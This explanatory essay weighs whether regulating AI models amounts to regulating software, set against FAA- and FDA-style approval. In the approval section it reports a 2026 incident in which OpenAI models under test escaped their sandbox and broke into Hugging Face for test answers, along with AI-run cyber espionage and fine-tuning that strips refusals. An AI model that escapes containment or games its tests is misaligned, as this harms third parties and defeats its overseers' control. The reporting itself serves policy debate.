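# Is Government Control of AI Models Like Government Control of Software?

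## What an AI model is, and where a government can act on it

An AI model is a very large set of numbers and the code that combines them with an input, such as a question, to produce an output, such as an answer. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators all run on models. The most capable current models are called frontier models. They can write working programs, find flaws in software and explain laboratory procedures. Since the early 2020s, lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and China have drafted rules for them. Some proposals would let officials test a model before its release, or block its release. Critics say a model is only mathematics or software, so requiring a licence to release one is like requiring a licence to publish an equation or a program. Supporters compare frontier models with aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors, which need a regulator's approval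 before anyone may sell or run them. Much of the dispute depends on what a model consists of and how it reaches its users.

### How training produces the weights

Engineers call the numbers in a model its weights, or parameters. To show legislators what weights look like, *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) prints the first ten from Llama 3 70B, a model that Meta made public. The list starts 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012, -0.0016. The full model has about 70 billion weights.

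The developer starts training with random weights. A program turns a passage of text into numbers, combines them with the weights by multiplication and addition, and compares the result with a target, usually the next word of the passage. It then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the result closer to the target, and repeats the process with the next passage. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights encode a good deal of grammar, fact and method, because these help to predict text.

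Developers call this stage pre-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, it uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a rough measure of a model's scale. In a later stage, post-training, developers use worked examples and rewards to push the model towards useful answers and away from harmful ones. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

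A developer chooses a model's training data, design and rewards, but no one chooses the individual weights that result. The developer therefore has to discover many of the model's abilities by trying it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use. Any government that wants to judge a model before its public release faces both problems.

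### The parts of a model and the product around it

An AI product has four parts. The architecture is the model's design, which sets how many layers of calculation it has and which operations each layer performs. The running code carries out those operations. For Llama 3 it is fewer than 300 lines, by Howard's count, and nearly all of its work is multiplying lists of numbers and adding up the results. The weights are the numbers that training produced. The fourth part is the software a company builds around the other three, including a chat window, filters that catch harmful requests, and access to the web and other tools. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with an interface and other software.

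*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) says that a model's weights alone offer their holder "nothing", but that anyone who also has the architecture can run or fine-tune the model with very little computing power. The code needed to run a model is rarely the obstacle. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) explains that companies run models on ordinary hardware using a few standard programs called inference engines, most of which are open source. The weights are the part an outsider lacks, which is why so many proposals focus on them.

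Lawyers need to distinguish the model from the product built on it, since different companies often supply the two. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 legal, standards and policy documents. They found few definitions of an "AI model", and these were often borrowed from definitions of an "AI system". They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that a system adds further components, including an interface. Two of their cases show why the distinction matters. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material, and attributed the fault to what they had built around the underlying model. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data behind its model, then allowed the service back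 once OpenAI had added disclosures. These changes to the service may have left the data in the model's weights.

Dangerous ability can also come from outside the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the abilities of current systems increasingly depend on the software around the model and on how much computing power the operator uses for each answer. The same weights can therefore perform better in one setting than in another, which a test of the model alone may miss.

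### Weights, source code and object code

Ordinary software exists in two forms. Programmers write source code in a language such as Python or C, and other programmers can read it. A program called a compiler translates source code into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor executes and that people seldom try to read. The two forms correspond closely. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) describes how, in principle, anyone with the source code and the same tools can rebuild the object code bit for bit and check that it matches.

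Weights resemble object code in that both are meant for machines and mean little to a human reader. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that even a skilled engineer could not tell what a list of weights means without running the model or analysing it by computer. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also place weights nearer to object code than to source code. But object code derives from a text that a programmer wrote, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) stresses, and weights do not. "No human writes them," Rozenshtein wrote with the legal scholars Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield in the law and national security publication Lawfare. The training code is not an equivalent text, because it only partly determines the weights. Hatta lists the other factors as the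 training data, the settings, the random numbers, the versions of the supporting software and the type of chip. Someone with only the training code therefore cannot rebuild the model, or even confirm that the published weights came from that code.

There is a case for a third category, data. A weight file contains no instructions for a processor, because the inference engine supplies those. The lawyer Paradis (2024) therefore classes weights as data in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, and compares them with a digital image, which is also unreadable until a program decodes it. This disagreement with Rozenshtein matters most for whether US law protects the publication of weights as speech. Others define software more broadly. *Wasted large language models* (2026) classes a model as software because it holds low-level instructions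 that a computer executes, a view that the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy popularised in 2017 as "Software 2.0". The two sides mostly agree about the facts but define software differently. Models are software if the word covers anything that directs a computer, but not if it covers only text that somebody composed and somebody else can check.

Until 2026, nobody could write a working network's weights directly, or translate them back into a program, except in laboratory exercises with special tools. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) confirmed in November that frontier models can now do both for small networks. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, for a network that plays the video game Breakout, and it produced working weights in a single reply, without using tools or training the network. Two AI models then independently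 translated one such network into Python source code, which made the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

The result did not carry over to a task that no short program can solve. Astra's networks for recognising handwritten digits were right about 50 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for a trained network of the same design. Astra could also pick out a small language model that someone had deliberately corrupted, often from the weights alone, but it never found what triggered the bad behaviour or described it. The Breakout network had 20,486 weights. Frontier models have billions or more, and people still neither write nor read their weights.

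### Open-weight and hosted models

Developers distribute models in two main ways. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, and run and modify the model on their own machines if they have the hardware. Gomes (2026) stresses in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that these users no longer depend on the provider. Open-weight models are often called open source, but most developers keep the training code and data private, and some attach licence conditions. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. The best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

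Hosted and open-weight models differ most in what the developer can do after release. The provider of a hosted model can fix it for everyone at once, watch for abuse and cut off a customer. The developer of an open-weight model can publish an improved version but cannot recall the copies people already have.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small amount of new data, and it changes the model's behaviour with little computation. Howard gives the example of Qwen 2, a model from China whose answers on Taiwan and Xinjiang followed the Chinese government's line. Outside developers fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version described Taiwan as a sovereign state and gave an account of the detention camps in Xinjiang. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusal to help with weapons. Some providers of hosted models sell fine-tuning,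 which they do on their own servers.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It copies some of the teacher's abilities at low cost, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have done it with as few as 1,000 examples. The student's developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so others can copy some of a hosted model's abilities even while its weights stay secret. Since distillation needs an existing teacher, it spreads abilities but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

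### Six points of control

A government can act at several points between the chip factory and the user. A rule regulates the model directly when it determines whether a particular model may be created, or who may have it and on what terms.

| Point of control | Who has to comply | What the rule governs | Is the model regulated directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chip makers, exporters, cloud companies | Who may buy or rent the hardware | No |
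| Training run | The developer | Whether and how a large run may start | Yes |
| Release of weights | The developer | Whether others may download the model | Yes |
| Access to a hosted model | The provider | Who may use the model, and with what safeguards | Yes, together with the product |
| The developer as a company | Large developers | Security, reporting and internal procedures | Only if the duties extend to particular models |
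| Use | Businesses and individuals who apply AI | What people do with it | No |

Regulators are drawn to chips because so few companies make them. Fewer than 20 factories produce the AI chips that matter, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, offer a similar point of control. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 survey of ways to govern models in use, cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government should require these companies to verify customers who develop advanced AI, as banks verify theirs to prevent money laundering. The survey also cites the reply that capable open-weight models have made this control partly obsolete, because people can run them outside the few large clouds. Governments can also act on several points at once. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry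 and Security issued a rule that expanded its controls on advanced chips and added controls on the weights of certain closed models.

The scheme that Mark and Scher analyse covers all three direct points. A developer would need approval to train a model, to release its weights and to offer access through an API. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have barred developers of the largest models from starting to train a model until they were able to shut it down fully. Howard objected that training only produces a list of numbers, and that harm becomes possible when someone connects the model to the outside world. On that view the law should cover working systems, including those a company runs internally, but not the release of weights. A rule about hosted access covers a model and a product at once, so it falls on the boundary that Sun and colleagues try to draw.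 Such a rule also has a drawback that rules on training lack, because checking individual requests means looking at what people ask. *Beyond Training* reports a warning that this makes the privacy problem worse.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company, applying their rules to firms that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. These firms' duties could extend beyond any single model, such as protecting research secrets or guarding against sabotage by staff. Rules on use are the furthest removed from the model. Many already exist; identity fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not the fraudster used AI.

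Choosing among these points is hard partly because no one in the chain knows everything that matters. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains that developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will apply them, that the businesses that adapt a model are often smaller and less expert, and that users know their own purposes but may be unaware of the model's flaws.

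### Two questions in one

Critics who say that regulating models is regulating software are making two claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the other. The first is that a model is the same kind of thing as software. This claim matters for principle and law, and it depends on how much weight to give the facts that a computer executes a model and that no person wrote it. The second is that controls on models would succeed or fail as controls on software have. This is a prediction about copying, borders and enforcement, and it depends on different facts.

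Whether a model counts as software does not determine how easily a government can control it. Even if courts decided that weights are nothing like a programmer's text, people could still copy a weight file as easily as any other file. A regulator could find the owner of the servers running a hosted model even if everyone agreed that the model was software.

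## The case that regulating models means regulating mathematics and software

Marc Andreessen made the best-known statement of this argument in March 2024, when he posted that "Restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips". Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, including OpenAI and xAI. In 2023 he had called the regulation of AI "the foundation of a new totalitarianism" (Hays, 2024, *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*).

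People who hold this view usually argue that a model is only mathematics, that it is a general-purpose tool whose maker cannot foresee or prevent later uses, that publishing it shares knowledge, and that control would favour large firms and fail anyway. These four arguments are easier to judge separately, because someone can reject the claim about mathematics and still accept the claim about tools.

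### Only mathematics

A model runs by multiplying and adding numbers, so a rule against running certain models is a rule against doing certain calculations, and nobody should need a licence to do arithmetic. A more practical worry in Andreessen's remark is that the mathematics, software and chips behind AI have many other uses, so officials trying to restrict AI would end up supervising many of those uses too.

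In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, Andreessen said that he had met members of the Biden administration earlier that year and told them the government could not lock down AI because people everywhere were teaching the mathematics behind it. He said they replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics of AI. This is Andreessen's recollection of a private conversation. Even if it is accurate, classifying research would go much further than a rule about who may release or run a finished model.

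Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered the "just math" argument at a conference in San Francisco in November 2024. He said that a brain is just mathematics too, because a neuron adds up its inputs and fires, and that by the same reasoning nobody should have feared Hitler. He objected that people can describe anything as mathematics, so the description cannot settle what the law may regulate. He also said the models of the time were not yet clever or autonomous enough to pose much serious risk.

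A defender of Andreessen can fairly reply that brains and models differ. Equations describe a brain only roughly and from the outside, while a model's working consists entirely of arithmetic. A person could in principle calculate a chatbot's next word by hand. But a program that steals money from bank accounts also consists of arithmetic, as does the software that steers a driverless car, and almost nobody thinks that either should be beyond the law. If being mathematics were enough to exempt a model, it would exempt all software.

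A rule on models would also leave most mathematics unregulated. If a government forbade the release of a particular file of weights, textbooks could still describe how to train and run a model.

The worry about side effects is harder to answer, but it depends on whether a government restricts every home computer, which would affect everyone, or a few very large training runs, which would affect a few companies. Andreessen's partner Martin Casado distinguishes between the items on Andreessen's list. In *a16z partner Martin Casado* (2024), he wrote that attempts "to regulate math" and to weaken encryption had failed every time, but that export limits on chips had brought the United States "limited but likely positive outcomes".

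### A general-purpose tool

In June 2024, the AI researcher and programmer Jeremy Howard published *Politicians can't change math*, which argues that mathematics limits what anyone can promise about a model after publishing it (Howard, 2024). The essay's title resembles Andreessen's slogan, but its argument is different.

Anyone who downloads a model can alter its weights, and altering fewer than 0.1 percent of them can completely change how it behaves. No test before release can therefore guarantee that every later version will be harmless, so a law that requires such a guarantee forbids release, whatever its drafters intend. Howard was criticising a draft of California's SB 1047 that, by his account, required a developer to state under penalty of perjury that its model would have no hazardous capability even if someone changed up to 25 percent of the weights. The bill's sponsor, Senator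 Scott Wiener, said that open-source developers would be able to comply. Howard replied that they could not, and that no politician could change that.

To show how odd the duty was, Howard compared it with a law on microwave ovens. The manufacturer would have to promise, under penalty of perjury, that an oven would cause no harm even after someone had modified a quarter of it, and would be liable for anything the modified ovens did. Manufacturers would stop selling ovens to the public, so people would have to take their food to a microwaving service. Howard expects the same result for AI, with users dependent on providers such as OpenAI.

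Howard does not oppose all regulation. He distinguishes between releasing a model and deploying a system. Releasing a model means sharing its weights, while deploying a system means running a model inside a product offered to users, such as ChatGPT. Most large technology companies release no models, he notes, so a government could regulate their systems without regulating open-weight models. He would also accept a rule that made developers responsible for what others do with a released model, provided nobody had changed it.

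Amodei's reply does not affect this argument, which does not rely on a model being mathematics. It would apply to any product that buyers could cheaply remake into something else. But the argument supports less than opponents of regulation sometimes claim, for three reasons.

First, Howard's argument covers only open-weight models, since the provider of a hosted model can still prevent a good deal of misuse after release. Requiring approval for hosted models might be unwise, but his argument would not show that.

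Second, Howard's argument establishes a trade-off but does not settle which side to choose. He says people can have an assurance that models will not cause harm or access to models outside the big companies, but not both. He prefers access, but a government that thought a particular model dangerous enough could accept all of his reasoning and choose the assurance.

Third, few laws demand certainty. Ramaswamy and Perault, two policy officials at Andreessen Horowitz, complain about a different duty in SB 1047, to "take reasonable care to ensure" that people could trace a model's actions back to it. Reasonable care is a lower standard than proof of harmlessness, and a developer can test how easily a few common modifications make a model dangerous. The microwave comparison also allows for such duties, since manufacturers must limit how much radiation a new oven leaks, although nobody holds them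 responsible for an oven its owner has rebuilt. A modified model can also endanger more people than a rebuilt oven, because anyone can copy it and pass it on.

The firm's current statement, Ramaswamy and Perault's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* (April 2026), relies heavily on the tool argument and omits the claim that a model is mathematics. Ramaswamy and Perault point out that one organisation may develop an open model, another may run it on its hardware, a third may build a service on it and a fourth may sell the finished product. They would usually hold the seller responsible for harm, and never the open-source developer for misuse further down the chain. They also repeat a comparison by Ben Brooks, then head of public policy at the AI company Stability AI, who said that requiring developers to trace a model's outputs was like requiring a paper company to monitor what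 its customers write.

Ramaswamy and Perault also warn of "bans in disguise", rules that an open developer cannot obey. Their example is a duty to revoke a user's licence, since open-source licences are irrevocable by definition.

The paper comparison works only if models add as little to a crime as paper does, and much of the dispute is over whether that is true of the most capable models. Ramaswamy and Perault also say that bad actors will "inevitably" misuse general-purpose open tools. A developer can therefore foresee some misuse, even without knowing who will commit it or how. The tool argument is then left with only the point that the developer cannot prevent misuse after release. That is a good reason not to punish developers for each later crime, but a weaker reason to let them publish without any prior check, because release is their last chance to prevent misuse.

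### Publication as the sharing of knowledge

Ramaswamy and Perault place open models in the tradition of open-source software, which anyone may use, study, modify and share. They cite economist Frank Nagle's estimate that open-source software is worth $8.8 trillion. They also describe Home Assistant, which began as one programmer's script for controlling home lights and had millions of installations by 2024. They argue that openness helps science because researchers can check and build on each other's results, and helps security because outsiders can look for flaws. On this view, stopping someone from publishing a model is like stopping them from publishing a paper.

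The comparison to mathematics and software fits some parts of a model release better than others. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that some developers publish only weights, while others add the architecture, notes on the data and the training code. People can read these additional materials to learn how the developer made the model. Many volunteers find bugs in source code by reading it, but they cannot do the same with weights. Researchers do learn from weights by experimenting on them in ways that a hosted model does not allow, so a ban on release would hinder that research. But a weights file, unlike a paper, also gives its holder a capability they can use. A government could restrict the file without restricting any papers. Whether US law would treat the file as speech depends on court rulings about computer code.

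Supporters of open models also argue that releasing these models adds little danger. This added danger is usually called marginal risk, although people measure it against different things. Casado compares AI with earlier computer systems, and would create new rules only for dangers that those systems did not pose. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency that reviewed open models for the Biden administration, compared them with closed ones. According to Ramaswamy and Perault, it advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them.

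Both judgements concerned the models of their time. As evidence, Casado said that GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many had thought too dangerous to release, had proved harmless, and that deepfakes had not swung the 2024 US election. His conclusion depended on there being no "material change in marginal risk", so new evidence about more capable models could overturn it.

### Large firms and failed controls

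Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so the rule burdens the small company more. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the biggest threat to technology start-ups. Perault, the head of AI policy at their firm, said in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that this "doesn't mean total deregulation". He wanted to avoid rules that cost more than they were worth, particularly for small firms. He raised the same concern about SB 813, a California bill that offered liability protection to companies that opted into a set of safety standards. He worried that if meeting the standards cost too much, only the biggest companies would get the protection.

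In July 2026, the economics writer James Pethokoukis applied the point to the federal government's informal national-security reviews, which can delay a model's release with little public explanation. In a passage quoted in Instapundit's blog post *JAMES PETHOKOUKIS*, he called this awkward for a wealthy frontier company and impossible for a start-up with an open model.

These are predictions, and Ramaswamy and Perault give no figure for what compliance would cost a small firm. A law can also exempt small firms by applying only above a certain size. Barkley and Chinault, who oppose such laws in *Right to compute explained*, written for the pro-innovation Abundance Institute, concede that SB 1047 was meant to reach only the largest developers. They object that it would have set a precedent for lower limits later. Companies also don't divide by size on regulation. In July 2026, 35 of them signed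 an open letter that warned Washington against restricting open models too far. The signatories included Microsoft, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia promoted the letter.

The claim that controls fail rests mainly on who they would not reach. Amodei warns that nobody can withdraw an open model after release. Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer of Mozilla, replies in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that a company can cut off only its own customers, and the people Amodei fears were never customers. Most of the developers that publish the strongest open models, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are outside Washington's control, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. Ramaswamy and Perault report that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. They think early American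 hostility to open models helped China take that lead.

Controls can both fail and hand large firms a monopoly if they bind law-abiding American developers and miss everyone else, which is what Krikorian and Andreessen Horowitz expect. The argument therefore depends on whom a rule can reach. It is strong against an American ban on open models that Chinese developers also publish, but much weaker against a rule for a hosted model whose abilities no open model yet matches, because the people the rule would stop from using it have no substitute.

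Andreessen's firm still holds its position in 2026, but the politics around it have changed. In April, Ramaswamy and Perault praised the Trump administration's support for open models and saw no calls in Congress for bans. By late June, Masnick (2026) was arguing in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* that Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Donald Trump partly over AI policy, and that his administration had then restricted AI. Masnick, a long-standing critic of the two, concluded that they had cared mainly about access to power. The open letter followed in July.

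In November, Reuters reported that officials were considering a rule that would make US companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The investor David Friedberg responded on the *All-In* podcast with the current form of the software argument. According to an account of the episode on the website Freedom Bunker (2026), he said that governments may regulate and punish what people do with software, but that limiting or labelling the software itself would create "a regulated monopoly" for closed products. His objection takes little account of how much milder a duty to disclose is than a ban.

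### "Right to compute" laws

Some state legislators have tried to write the software argument into law, though the idea is older than the statutes. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* (2023) considered a government limit on the size of AI models. Supporters of the limit could say that it applied to computation and affected expression only incidentally. Opponents could answer that these models produce text, images and music, so limiting them limits expression. The essay contrasts these models with driverless cars, whose computations steer a vehicle and express nothing.

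The first statute was the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025). It applies when state or local government restricts people's ability to own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes in a way that infringes their rights to property and free expression. Such a restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a test close to the strictest that US courts apply. The act defines computational resources to include hardware, software, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. It lists some interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing with nuisances from data centres.

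The act also requires anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy. An earlier draft required a way to shut such systems down, but according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, legislators reduced this to the written policy.

Supporters say the act shifts the burden of proof, so that the government has to justify restricting a technology and citizens no longer have to show that it is lawful. Barkley and Chinault give the examples of a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server and a start-up that needs a licence because its product uses advanced AI. They stress that fraud and theft remain crimes whatever tools the criminal uses.

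Montana's act offers limited protection. It does not change federal law, so it could not stop Congress from requiring licences for frontier models, and a later Montana legislature could repeal it. The act refers to owning and using computing resources but not to publishing them, so it is unclear how far it would protect a developer who wants to release weights.

Ohio's bill is broader. It would protect the "lawful use, development, deployment, or possession" of computing resources, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the legislature's research staff. A committee had approved it by August 2026, but the full House had not voted on it, according to the Ohio House's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* page. The New Hampshire House passed a bill in March 2026, and the Senate sent it for further study in May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's docket for *relative to the right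 to compute* (2026). South Carolina legislators have also introduced a bill. Arizona's narrower law, enacted in 2025, only stops local governments from restricting computing at home.

These measures go against the general trend in the states. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state laws on AI in the first half of the year.

Critics say right-to-compute laws mainly help large corporations because they weaken local control over AI projects, according to Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US*. An early dispute over Montana's act, which concerns a data centre rather than anyone's home server or model, gives that view some support. Vanderby (2026), in *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*, describes a company's plan for a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview. More than 7,000 people signed a petition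 to require approval from two-thirds of county voters for any such project. The act counts data centre nuisances as a reason to intervene, but county commissioners were still unsure in September 2026 whether they could regulate the project at all. The commission's chair, Mark Morse, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

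## The case that the most capable models should need approval like dangerous products

Supporters of approval care more about what a model can do than what it consists of. They argue that a frontier model can carry out harmful work itself, that its makers cannot fully predict its behaviour, and that nobody can recall copies after release. If that is right, someone has to check for serious dangers before release, and a company racing its competitors should not be the only judge.

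*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, recounts how the S.E. Massengill company began selling a liquid version of the drug sulfanilamide in 1937. Its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether the drug was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938, Congress required companies to give regulators evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Salvador thought AI in 2024 resembled the drug trade before that law, because any tests before release were voluntary.

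### What supporters point to

The evidence that models can do harmful work themselves comes mainly from hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool to target about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The paper-company comparison fits this case badly because, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work and people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack.

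The campaign succeeded against only a few of its targets. The model sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its work. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) add in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the attackers' tools were mostly ordinary open-source software, and that known AI-run campaigns have exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems. The case also doesn't show that approval would have helped. The attackers misused a product already on sale, and Anthropic's own monitoring caught them. A test before release might have revealed how easy the product's safeguards were to bypass, but nobody can know whether it would have.

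Supporters rely more on how quickly models are improving. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack against a company network. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress on it. By early 2026 they could complete more than half of it for about £65 per attempt. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, credits its Claude Mythos Preview model with finding thousands of serious software flaws in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. There is less evidence for other dangers, such as biological weapons, which Amodei describes as a risk that may soon follow.

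The best-known example of behaviour that developers did not expect came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype. It had made them less likely to refuse such work and was running them in a test environment it thought was isolated. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with its public models. *AI Briefing*, a newsletter from the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that days later Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own security tests. In August, Meta said that its AI had hacked another company.

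Woodward and Rogoyski reject the phrase "gone rogue", which many news reports used for OpenAI's models, because it shifts responsibility away from the people who turned off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. In their view, the models followed their instructions to find complex routes through computer systems, and nobody had reliably enforced any limits. This is a fair criticism of talk about machine intentions, but it does not refute the supporters' point, because OpenAI had still not foreseen what its models would do in a test it designed itself. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, said it is becoming harder to understand why models act as they do.

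The argument about recall applies most clearly to open-weight models. In 1937, federal inspectors could track down the remaining bottles of Massengill's medicine, but no inspector can collect every copy of a file. The argument is weaker for hosted models because the provider can switch them off. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models for every customer within hours of a government order. But a provider can't switch off a stolen copy, and Salvador cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that even large investments in security might not stop the most capable states from stealing weights. The case for approving hosted models therefore depends mostly on the risk of theft and on how much harm a model could do before its provider noticed.

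### Who would decide, and by what standard

In 2023 and 2024, Amodei feared that detailed laws would target the wrong dangers. He says Anthropic had seen this with its own safety policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. The company therefore supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and test results, and left stricter rules for later.

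By June 2026, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough for binding rules. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants the United States to adopt a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a model's release if it judged from the tests that the risks were unacceptable. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

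The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay offers several ways to do this. An agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required reports, if the evaluator was not independent or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until the developer had corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could make the agency go to court for these remedies, except perhaps when a catastrophe was imminent. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of a model's risk, but then it could do nothing about a danger that the evaluator had missed. Anthropic admits that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

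Anthropic's framework gives government less power than the FAA has. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new design until the FAA approves it. Under the framework, a developer that had met its reporting duties could release a model without permission, and the agency could intervene only after finding a violation. Salvador thinks the difference is small in practice, since a regulator that can order a recall effectively controls releases. That is plausible for hosted models, but a power that officials use only after release comes too late for open-weight models.

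Others question Anthropic's motives. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its own dominance, or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. The framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so it would exempt a typical start-up but not a company growing towards those limits. Other large developers want weaker rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block a release.

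Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, which led to the worldwide shutdown. The government said a tester had found a dangerous way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic said the flaw was narrow and had exposed only minor problems. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the order "standardless" and urged Congress to set standards and a process for any future controls of this kind. Supporters of approval can argue that the government already stops models, and that a law would at least make it give reasons. Opponents can reply that officials who acted this way without a law may not respect the safeguards in a new one.

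A coalition of 20 organisations wants the government to have a larger part in setting the rules. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. Citing that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, they asked that the government set and enforce mandatory safety standards, require independent audits, and continue to let states pass stricter laws. Under Anthropic's framework, by contrast, each developer would write its own safety framework and an outside evaluator would review its account of the risks. The signatories did not mention licences or say what should happen to a model that fails an audit.

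Neither proposal had become federal law by December 2026. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump in September, but its provisions on safety auditors are voluntary, AP reports. In a poll the same month, 64 percent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. That suggests support for stricter rules, though it doesn't show which ones people want.

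### Aircraft, medicines and reactors as templates

Mark and Scher name three American regulators as models for AI approval: the FAA, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

| Regulator | What it examines | When a company needs approval | What follows approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | An aircraft design, through ground tests and test flights | Before producing and selling the aircraft | Monitoring, with the power to ground a fleet |
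| FDA | A drug's dose and toxicity, then its safety and effectiveness in trials with patients | Before selling the drug; trials also take place under supervision | Monitoring for later harm |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A reactor and its protection against accidents | Before building it, and again before operating it | Inspectors on site |

Salvador bases his scheme mainly on the FAA. A developer planning to train a model above a compute threshold would first ask a new agency for permission, describing the model, its expected abilities and the security of the developer's systems. During training, the agency and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The agency would then repeat a sample of the experiments with full access to the model, much as FAA pilots fly new aircraft themselves. If the model passed, the agency would set the conditions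 under which the developer could deploy it. Periodic tests, incident reports and inspections would continue afterwards.

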